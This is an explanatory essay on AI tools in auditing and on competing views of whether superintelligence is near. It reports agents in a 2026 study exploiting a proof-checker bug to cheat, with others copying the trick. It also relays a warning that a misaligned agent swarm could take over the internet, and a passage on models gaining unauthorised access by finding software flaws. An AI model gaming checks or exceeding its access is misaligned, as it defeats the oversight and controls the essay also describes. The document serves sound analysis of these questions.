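In many agent systems, one language model acts as what the FRC calls the orchestrator. It interprets the goal, breaks it into tasks, assigns them to other models or programs and combines the results. An early mistake can undermine all the later work. For example, if the orchestrator leaves out part of the goal, the system may answer the wrong question even if every later step goes well. During a long job, the system may also have to shorten its record of the instructions to fit the model's limited working space, and the rewording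 can gradually change the goal.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 20-step job has only an 82% chance of being right throughout. Checks along the way can improve those odds, so the guidance recommends points where a person or another program reviews the work before it continues. A designer can also fix the sequence of steps in advance, which makes the agent more predictable but less able to deal with something unexpected.

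Smaller firms are far behind. In a survey by the accounting technology company CPA.com, a third of audit firms said they used no AI, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors adopting new tech and methods, but many lag behind*.

### Whether the tools make audits better

Regulators know a fair amount about which tools firms use but very little about whether they work. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covered the six largest firms in the UK: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. It found that some of their tools used machine learning to go through every journal entry or sale and pick out unusual ones. At that point, the firms used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids.

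All six firms tested each tool before audit teams could use it, but none formally measured its effect on audit quality afterwards. They mainly counted how many teams used the most popular tools, typically to work out how many software licences to buy. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations as part of approving it. The firms described these practices in the spring and summer of 2024, and some have probably improved them since.

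The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the auditing standards that most countries use, held eight discussions with 243 people in late 2025. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that firms use AI to detect anomalies, test transactions in detail, check figures in the financial statements against the underlying records, and find the right part of the firm's methodology. Participants expected AI agents to eventually run whole audit processes under human oversight. Some firms monitor their tools in use and have procedures for odd behaviour, but practice varies a lot. The board decided to write non-binding guidance, which it can update faster than a standard.

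In a 2026 report on technology, the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) warns that auditors may over-rely on programs by accepting their output without enough scepticism, according to Acts Online's summary, *IFIAR* (2026). *IFIAR* (2026) also notes that the report does not fully assess how effective the tools are.

Inspection results don't show whether AI improves audits. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the PCAOB saw audit quality continue to improve in 2025 across a broad range of the firms it inspected. According to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*, inspectors worldwide found a problem in 35% of the audits they examined in 2025, up from 34% a year earlier and 26% in 2022. Neither source separates audits that used AI from those that did not, and inspectors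 tend to choose riskier audits, so the samples aren't typical.

PCAOB officials have been both hopeful and worried about AI. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said that the regulator had fallen behind on the technology and that firms needed clear principles for checking and documenting their AI (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). George Botic, then acting chair, acknowledged that AI was improving parts of the audit but thought it could weaken qualities that make a good auditor (NYSSCPA, *PCAOB Officials Flag Opportunities and Risks as AI and Private Equity Expand*). His successor, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026).

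*PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the audit regulator, the PCAOB, set up five new enforcement units in November 2026 and named one of them "super intelligence". Attorneys, accountants and other employees staff the unit.

### What separates these tools from superintelligence

A journal-entry detector stays narrow because its engineers fixed its task when they chose which ledger columns to use. If the client adds a column or changes its account codes, someone has to prepare the data and train the network again.

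The detector also has no information about the client's business. To protect confidentiality, Schreyer and colleagues replaced every value in their ledgers with a code that nobody could turn back into the original. The network still worked because it relies only on which codes tend to occur together, but it could not distinguish rent from wages. An auditor who knows that the client sold its headquarters in June expects a huge, unusual entry that month, but the detector lacks that information.

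A program that learns what is normal from past entries can learn to classify fraud as normal, for example when a manager has posted the same false invoice every month. The fraud predictor of Bao and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it can only detect the kinds of fraud in its records. Both programs only produce a score. They don't request the contract behind a strange entry or follow a payment to a second company, and they have no goal that would lead them to do so.

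The newer language-model tools share only some of these limits. The audit firm, not the model, often restricts them to a fixed task. In the FRC's contract example, the auditor has to use prompts that specialists wrote and tested, although the underlying model could also draft a letter or explain a tax rule. The tool's narrow use is therefore better evidence of the firm's caution than of what the model can do.

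Language models depend on past data too, which the FRC lists among their basic limitations. A firm can partly compensate by giving the model current accounting standards and the client's own documents. People also learn from the past, so this limit alone would not rule out superintelligence. The relevant test is how well a system copes with situations its training did not cover, and the detector copes much worse than a language model.

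Agents differ most from the older tools in how they pursue goals, as some can plan their own steps. A person or the system's designers still choose the goal, and a well-designed system stops for approval at set points. Firms could loosen this restriction on how they use agents.

Understanding is harder to judge. The FRC's guidance describes language models as reproducing statistical patterns in text without truly understanding meaning, context or logic. That is a strong claim, since language models now produce original mathematical proofs, and a good one can explain why the sale of a headquarters would lead to a strange entry in June. But it can do this for a particular client only if it learns of the sale from a document or a person. A human auditor also learns from walking around the warehouse and noticing when the finance director avoids a question, and an assistant that works from the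 files misses this unless someone writes it down.

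## The case that superintelligence is close

People who expect superintelligence soon start their argument with frontier models and the fast growth of the computing power behind them. One of the most careful versions is *From AGI to ASI*, in which Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might develop once it matches a typical person. They give no date, but they argue that nobody can rule out years of further acceleration and that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence.

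### Tenfold growth each year

Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends. For six decades, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Over the last decade, investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Algorithms have also become more efficient, so each year developers need only about a third as much computation to get the same result. Researchers can measure this by checking how much computation newer methods need to match an old milestone, such as the accuracy of the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet.

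$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25 \approx 10$$

The product is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by efficiency gains. A developer whose effective compute has grown tenfold can do work that would have taken ten times the hardware at the old efficiency. The table shows how each factor compounds if it stays constant.

| Trend | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
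|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 8 times | 58 times |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5 times | 98 times | 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 243 times | 59,000 times |
| All three, rounded down | 10 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| No further growth in investment, rounded down | 4 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

If models needed no more computation than they do now, companies could run ten billion copies of a model for every copy they can run today. That is more copies than there are people on Earth.

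Investment is the least secure of the three factors. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, took in $89 billion from data centres in one quarter of 2026, according to *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026). That is about $356 billion a year. If this revenue grew to 2.5 times its size each year, it would reach $35 trillion in five years, more than a quarter of current world output, and would exceed all of it in the seventh year. Only an economy that AI had already made vastly larger could pay for that. Nvidia's managers expect its total revenue to grow by about 70% in the next fiscal year, well short of the 150% this pace would require.

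The ten-billion figure is therefore hard to believe, but the argument does not depend on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest labs can afford now, such as generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization", and it would happen even if no model became more capable than today's best.

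Algorithms are a less certain factor than the table suggests. Estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to sixfold. Researchers also find better algorithms partly by running experiments on ever larger computers, so the gains might slow if investment slowed.

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

More computing power alone does not make a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AI could get from the level of a typical person to superintelligence, which they define as outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually any task. They expect developers to pursue all four at once, and they expect progress on one to help the others.

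Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. It is the only route with a record that forecasters can extrapolate, because the errors of language models have fallen along fairly smooth curves as the models grew. The theoretical argument for scaling starts from AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, which combines a perfect predictor with a planner. Training a network to predict a huge and varied body of text arguably builds a rough version of the predictor, and developers could then add the planning. Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical barrier between today's methods and superintelligence, but they call the argument incomplete.

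Developers may also need new methods. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it does not learn on the job as a new employee does. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods will not produce even AGI without additions such as continual learning and much longer memory, which many researchers are working on. A more radical change, such as a different network design or chips that work more like neurons, could bring a sudden jump, but nobody can predict when someone will come up with one.

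The third route is for many AI agents to form a collective, such as a fully automated company, that is more capable than any of its members. People could design such a collective, or it could emerge from a market in which agents buy and sell services.

The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Genewein and colleagues compare it with three ways humans became more capable. AI can improve its own code and chips, which resembles genetic evolution but is far faster. It can also produce material for the next model to learn from, much as people pass on knowledge in books. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, while its underlying design stayed the same. Finally, agents can specialise, as people do, and the resources this saves can be used to run more agents with narrower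 specialities.

Recursive improvement could make superintelligence arrive suddenly. Suppose that AI takes a year to double the speed of AI research. At the new speed the next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three, and so on. The total time in years is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Real growth levels off long before infinity because chips, energy or time for experiments run short. It might level off far above human ability or soon after it starts, and Genewein and colleagues think nobody yet understands the process well enough to say which.

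### The advantages of digital minds

A company with enough computers can copy an AI system, speed it up and give it more working memory, none of which anyone can do to a human brain.

The ability to copy a trained model may matter most. Training an auditor takes years, and training a second one takes just as long. A company can copy a trained model exactly, including everything it has learned and whatever it holds in memory at that moment. An audit firm could start a thousand copies for the busy season and shut them down afterwards without losing what they had learned. If a computer failed, the firm could restore the copy from a backup or move it to a better machine.

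Identical copies of a model can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that each copy's experience would make to the parameters. People have to explain what they have learned to one another, which is slow and leaves most of the experience out. Averaging mostly helps during training at present, because the parameters stay fixed once a model is in use. Copies in use have to rely on written notes and shared files, but a language model can read several books in seconds.

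Brains may still have some advantages over machines. They may be more energy-efficient in principle. Genewein and colleagues also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract ideas because they take in and pass on information so slowly. A machine that reads everything at once may never need to form such ideas. Models seem to pick up many human abstractions from human writing, but it isn't clear whether that is enough.

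### Whether enough ordinary minds make a superintelligence

The argument from these advantages may be the strongest part of the case because it does not require any single model to be exceptionally intelligent. Even if models stop improving after developers build AGI, companies can run more copies each year, and run each one faster, as long as effective compute keeps growing.

Human organisations already do things that none of their members could do alone, and an organisation made up of copies of an AI might coordinate better. The head of a large company cannot talk to every employee, so information passes through layers of managers and loses detail at each one. An AI running the organisation could talk to every copy. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence.

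The numbers involved are not outlandish. Doing the 200,000 years of expert labour in DeepMind's comparison within one year would take 200,000 copies, if each copy is as good as an expert and works at human speed. A company that could afford 1,000 copies when it first reached that level would need 200 times as many. If the number it could afford grew tenfold a year, reaching 200,000 would take a little over two years. At fourfold growth, it would take just under four.

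The argument is weakest in assuming that each copy is as good as an expert. DeepMind defines AGI by the abilities of a typical person, and 200,000 typical people could not design a vaccine, however well they worked together. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, as current models are, which would help a lot. But if every copy has the same blind spot, adding more copies will not remove it. Human teams benefit from members who know different things and make different mistakes. Researchers don't yet know whether copies of one model can get the same benefit from being given different instructions. Today's groups of agents often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

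Mistakes can also spread through a group of agents as fast as knowledge. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating.

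The collective argument is therefore most convincing for work that people can divide into parts and check reliably, such as searching software for security flaws. It is weaker for work that depends on one long chain of thought or whose results nobody can quickly judge. A superintelligence by DeepMind's definition would have to do well at both kinds of work.

### What industry leaders have claimed

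Executives have made bolder statements than the DeepMind researchers, but the most widely reported ones are about AGI, not superintelligence.

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 were "coming online next", but he made no claim about superintelligence in the post. Duprey reports that eleven days earlier Huang had told investors that AI had achieved AGI "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". The phrase "for many tasks" is odd here, because the "general" in AGI is supposed to mean nearly all tasks.

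OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more tentative. In an interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson before the launch, he said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added: "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Thompson, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, 2026). According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI总裁*, a Chinese report on the interview, he expected one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) to cross most people's threshold for AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test.

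Shane Legg of DeepMind disagreed with both of them, telling the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The new DeepMind Institute, which Legg helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In its launch essay, the institute acknowledges that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but predicts that developers will close those gaps soon. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

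In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

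In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain" and proposed laws to limit its speed of development. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he said AI might be able to build its successors without people "in the near future", but did not claim it already could. Such recursive improvement may lead to superintelligence but is not the same thing.

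Dario Amodei thinks that "a country of geniuses in a data center" is only a few years away, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. If those geniuses covered nearly every field and cooperated well, they would amount to a superintelligence by most definitions.

### Whether to believe people who sell AI

Huang, Brockman and Amodei all profit if others believe them. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter before Huang's post was $96 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. TechSpot made this objection in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and their price depends on what investors expect its models to do. Even a warning about a product's dangers can work as advertising, because it makes the product sound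 powerful.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence beyond the speaker's word. Huang's statement offers very little, since he never said what would count as AGI. Amodei's deserves more weight because he has asked for laws that would restrict his own company, Anthropic, and because it put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

So far, though, Anthropic has given up only a little. Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Anthropic committed to 14. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. The waits would total only 84 days even over six generations of models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Anthropic is itself racing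 to build superintelligence.

The best reply to the objection is that people outside the companies have reached similar conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that there are many sceptics but reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, and that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The figures for hardware and algorithms also come largely from published research, which anyone can check. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the labs "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. That seems right for detailed claims that outsiders can test, but the bare announcement that AGI has arrived adds almost nothing to the case.

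### Whether more computing power means more ability

The more serious objection is that a trend in computing power does not establish a similar trend in ability. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute cuts a model's prediction errors by 10%. A thousandfold increase would cut them by 27%, and a ten-billionfold increase by 65%. This relationship also does not predict which new abilities a model gains when its errors fall by a given amount.

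The efficiency figures have a similar limit. They show that developers need fewer resources each year to reach an old level of performance, but not how hard it will be to reach a level that no system has reached.

Genewein and colleagues accept that if each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth in compute produces only one step a year, which is steady progress but no explosion. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. They cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that models had recently improved faster on many tests and reached the top of the scale on more of them. This suggests that recent progress has not fit the steady case well. But tests measure only the tasks they include, and past trends have not always continued.

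The collective argument is a better reply, because it requires extra computing power only to run more copies, and extra computing power certainly makes that possible. But how much a group gains from each additional copy is uncertain. The reply also works only once developers have reached AGI, and figures for computing power can't show when that will happen. Genewein and colleagues accept that it may take longer than a few years.

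## The case that AI will change the world slowly

Even if companies build AGI within a few years, the economy may take decades to absorb it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread about as slowly as earlier inventions of similar importance. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

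Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but think the economic effects would still be gradual even if researchers could speed up their methods without limit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) even agreed that AGI has arrived in one sense. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better.

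### Four stages between a model and its effects

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of new methods, the products that companies build with them, and the spread of those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide that spread into early adoption and adaptation, in which organisations rearrange their work around the technology. The programming examples below come from the slides.

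| Stage | Example from programming | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | large language models | shortages of chips and money; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | an AI code editor | making something that usually works into something customers can rely on |
| Early adoption | individuals creating simple apps | people have to change their habits and learn where the tool fails |
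| Reorganisation of work | software made to fit each user | companies, professions and laws have to change |

AI products take time to develop because mistakes in the real world can have serious consequences. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But that loop took over two decades because developers couldn't safely test unreliable software on large numbers of public roads.

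Testing can also mislead. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

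Early adoption can look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A free product can reach many people quickly, but they still have to work out what it is useful for.

### Forty years of electric factories

Reorganising work is the slowest stage, and the electrification of factories is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, in New York, in 1882. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards, until about 1920.

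A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor but kept the shaft, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and laid out the whole building around the production line. Owners also had to hire and train differently, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy.

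The comparison with factory electrification is imperfect because an office that wants a language model already has computers and an internet connection, while a factory owner had to wait for power lines and then rebuild. But the office still has to redesign how it works, as did factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old drive shaft. A company that uses AI to write the same reports for the same meetings has not yet made that change.

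### One audit firm and one new tool

Suppose a much better model comes out in April 2027, and an audit firm wants to use it to read clients' contracts and choose which ones to test. The firm first has to build a tool around the model and validate it on contracts for which specialists already know the right answers, and doing both in five months would be quick.

The contracts belong to the clients, so each client has to agree to the new system, and its lawyers will ask where the data goes and whether the model's developer keeps any of it. Staff also have to learn what the tool tends to miss. If that takes four more months, the firm is ready in January 2028, when it starts its main work on accounts for 2027. Partners sign those audits in the spring. Inspectors examine a sample of the files over the following months and might publish their findings in 2029. The firm doesn't learn until then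 whether its regulator accepts the evidence the tool helped produce.

These durations are guesses, but they show which delays AI could remove. If AI cut the nine months of preparation to one, the tool would be ready in May 2027, but the firm would still have to wait until January for most companies to close their books. The release date in this example favors the slow view, though. If the model had come out in November, faster preparation would have saved the firm a year.

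Liability will slow adoption for longer than the other obstacles. The partner who signs an audit opinion remains responsible for it, and investors can sue the firm if an AI tool overlooks a clause that makes the accounts wrong. Narayanan thinks an AI agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without people, and doing high-stakes work. An agent that ran an audit alone would need all three.

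A firm can adopt AI quickly at first, as EY did when it announced AI agents for 160,000 audits. Firms then take longer to decide how many trainees to hire, what to charge for an audit that takes half the hours, and what counts as audit evidence.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who talk about "intelligence" confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do, while power is the ability to change one's environment, which depends on tools, access and authority as well as skill. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and technology. The distinction is the source of the title *Intelligence Isn't Power*, given to Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show.

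On this view, a disaster requires two steps. Growing capability must give AI systems power, and the systems must then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means getting AI to act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs like the circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock market crash. For example, a model that can read a client's ledger but not write to it cannot pay a false invoice, however capable it is.

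That works only as long as the access controls hold. A model good enough at finding software flaws could gain access that nobody gave it, and its capability would then turn directly into power. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that automated tools had outdone people at finding flaws for years, and that defenders benefited because they knew their own systems best. They also accepted that AI might upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They noted that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption may therefore protect jobs for a while without protecting anyone from crime.

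Unusually, Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence compares AI with experts who have only the technology of 2010. A system could easily beat those experts and still do no better than a team that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess is an exception, since a grandmaster working with a chess engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. They think few other tasks are like that, while their opponents expect more such tasks to emerge.

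### How far anyone can beat a good forecaster

In many tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, chance sets a limit that people have nearly reached. Forecasting shows how this could work. Suppose that an event has a probability *p* of happening and a forecaster announces the probability *q*. A common way to score forecasts is to charge a penalty equal to the squared gap between *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty is

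$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error, which even a perfect forecaster would have. If *p* is 0.7, it is 0.21. A decent forecaster who says 60% has an average error of 0.22, so a perfect forecaster's error would be less than 5% lower.

But *p* depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone with excellent private polling might rightly give a candidate a 95% chance of winning when everyone else can justify only 70%, and the irreducible part of the penalty then falls from 0.21 to about 0.05. The argument therefore holds only if trained people already extract almost everything the available information can tell them. The economics blog Noahpinion defends a version of this premise, arguing that data is limited and that even an infinitely advanced model could extract only the information it contains.

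Narayanan compares such tasks to predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible for any system. But forecasts for the next few days improved for decades as meteorologists got better measurements and faster computers, so a hard limit on some tasks does not mean that people have reached the limit on all of them.

The essay makes this testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports how the forecasting prediction stood in the summer. In a tournament of about fifty questions run by the forecasting site Metaculus, people took the top two places and an AI built by the startup Preseen came third. On another Metaculus scale, the best AI systems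 were at an estimated 31 points and top professionals at 36. The systems were gaining 0.9 points a month, a rate that would bring them level with the professionals around the start of 2027.

If AI only matched human forecasters, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not clearly outperform them. If AI's scores level off near the human level, that would be good evidence for the ceiling Narayanan and Kapoor propose in other fields too. If the scores keep rising, human forecasters had not reached the limit of what can be predicted. Astral Codex Ten, which generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had found no decisive refutation of this prediction, expects a clear answer by about 2028.

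### Whether AI can skip the queue

Critics have challenged the speed limits on several grounds. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses, the first of which is that adoption will be slow.

One reply is that AI can do the work of its own adoption. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a client's records, draft the training course and run the tests. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it lacks a skill, a company can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. This seems right about a lot of office work, but doing the work faster does not shorten the wait for a financial year to end, or for patients in a drug trial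 to get better or worse. Drug trials often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people.

Another reply is that a general model needs far less tailoring than earlier machines did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for translation, where language models have made building an application almost trivial. For work in which errors have serious consequences, they see reliability as the obstacle. A paper they both co-authored, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, and a firm could safely give it those. Or it might fail at random 30% of the time on every task, which would give it only about a 1.4% chance of getting a monthly bank reconciliation right all year. Standard tests do not distinguish between these two cases. Narayanan reports that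 over roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

The strongest objection to the slow view is that AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for anyone else. A lab can put a finished model to work on the next one a day later, without having to persuade clients or satisfy inspectors. Narayanan answers that such recursive improvement would not automatically lead to humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence. The term could mean that a program tests thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, or that AI replaces the hundreds of thousands of researchers who now contribute ideas to the field. He expects the gains to come mainly in things a computer can check, such as speed. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026)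 reports that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote in initial tests.

This answer is a better defence of the claim about the economy than of the claim about superintelligence. A system can count as a superintelligence before anyone uses it, so a lab could have one running in a data centre while most audit firms were still arguing with clients about access to last year's contracts.

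### Where the two camps agree

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as the essay, describes a fast route to superintelligence. Its writers expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the kind of gradual economic growth that earlier technologies brought. In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

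According to a summary of Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, both sides still think that AI will matter at least about as much as the internet, and that rare errors could keep it unfit for work requiring high assurance until at least 2029. Both regard alignment as unsolved. They would keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and require developers to be open about their work and submit to independent audits. They would also prevent recursive improvement that nobody outside is monitoring, which is a concession from the side that considers a sudden takeoff unlikely.

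### What 2026 did to the argument

The economy has mostly behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with them about AI's dangers, but in May he accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that its effects on jobs had been slow. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his evidence, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

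Programming is a harder test of this view because programmers adopted AI agents quickly. Narayanan estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and neither has shrunk. If AI made that third ten times faster, the whole job would still take 70% as long as before. When he and his colleagues looked at companies that had blamed layoffs on AI, they found every one was under financial pressure.

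Other events fit this view less well. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92 from a single prompt. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs. But they accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, which weakens the idea that unreliability will hold them back for decades. In July, Narayanan thought language models were nowhere near making the great creative leaps of human science, except possibly in narrow domains. By the end of October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computers can check proofs, so the result fits his view that AI does best where checking is easy, but those narrow domains now include some of the deepest questions in computer science.

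Ordinary economic figures cannot settle whether AI will change the world slowly, because someone who expects a takeoff in 2028 also expects fairly ordinary figures in 2026. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive improvement breaks the pattern. In November, he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. Kapoor and colleagues put measuring progress towards recursive improvement first on its agenda.

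## The case that superintelligence is a misleading concept

Some researchers think superintelligence is so badly defined that no predicted date for its arrival can be right or wrong, though they don't necessarily expect AI to stay weak. They argue that abilities do not lie on one scale, that human intelligence is too specialised to be the standard for "general", and that the term mostly serves marketing. These arguments are independent, and some are much better than others.

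### One scale for many abilities

The word "superintelligence" suggests a single scale on which machines rank above people. Fletcher and Khan argue that a single measure poorly represents the many kinds of human competence, so "human-level" is not one threshold. Companies rarely say whether they are comparing AI with the best person at a task, an average person or someone picked at random. Tests also tend to use tidy problems, while people often show intelligence when goals conflict and information is missing.

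Suppose that system A finds 90% of the flaws in a set of programs and handles 40% of customer complaints well, while system B manages 60% and 80%. If both jobs count equally, B has the higher average, 70% to 65%. If finding flaws counts three times as much, A leads by 77.5% to 65%. Which system is "more intelligent" therefore depends on the weights someone chooses.

A single score works better for people than for machines, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Machines need not follow that pattern. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* that a computer could be a bundle of programs written only to answer IQ questions. It might get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

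If one system is better than another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Bostrom and DeepMind define superintelligence as outperforming people in virtually every field, so they can do without a common scale for abilities in different fields, but they still need a list of fields and a rule for how many a system may fall short in.

Without that rule, the arrival date can vary widely. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI may improve unevenly. If it outperformed the best human groups on 90% of tasks in 2031, 95% in 2035 and 99% in 2048, any of those years could count as the date it did so on "virtually all" tasks. The objection seriously weakens a forecast that names one year, but it barely affects the idea that machines could outperform people on nearly all tasks.

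### Whether people are general

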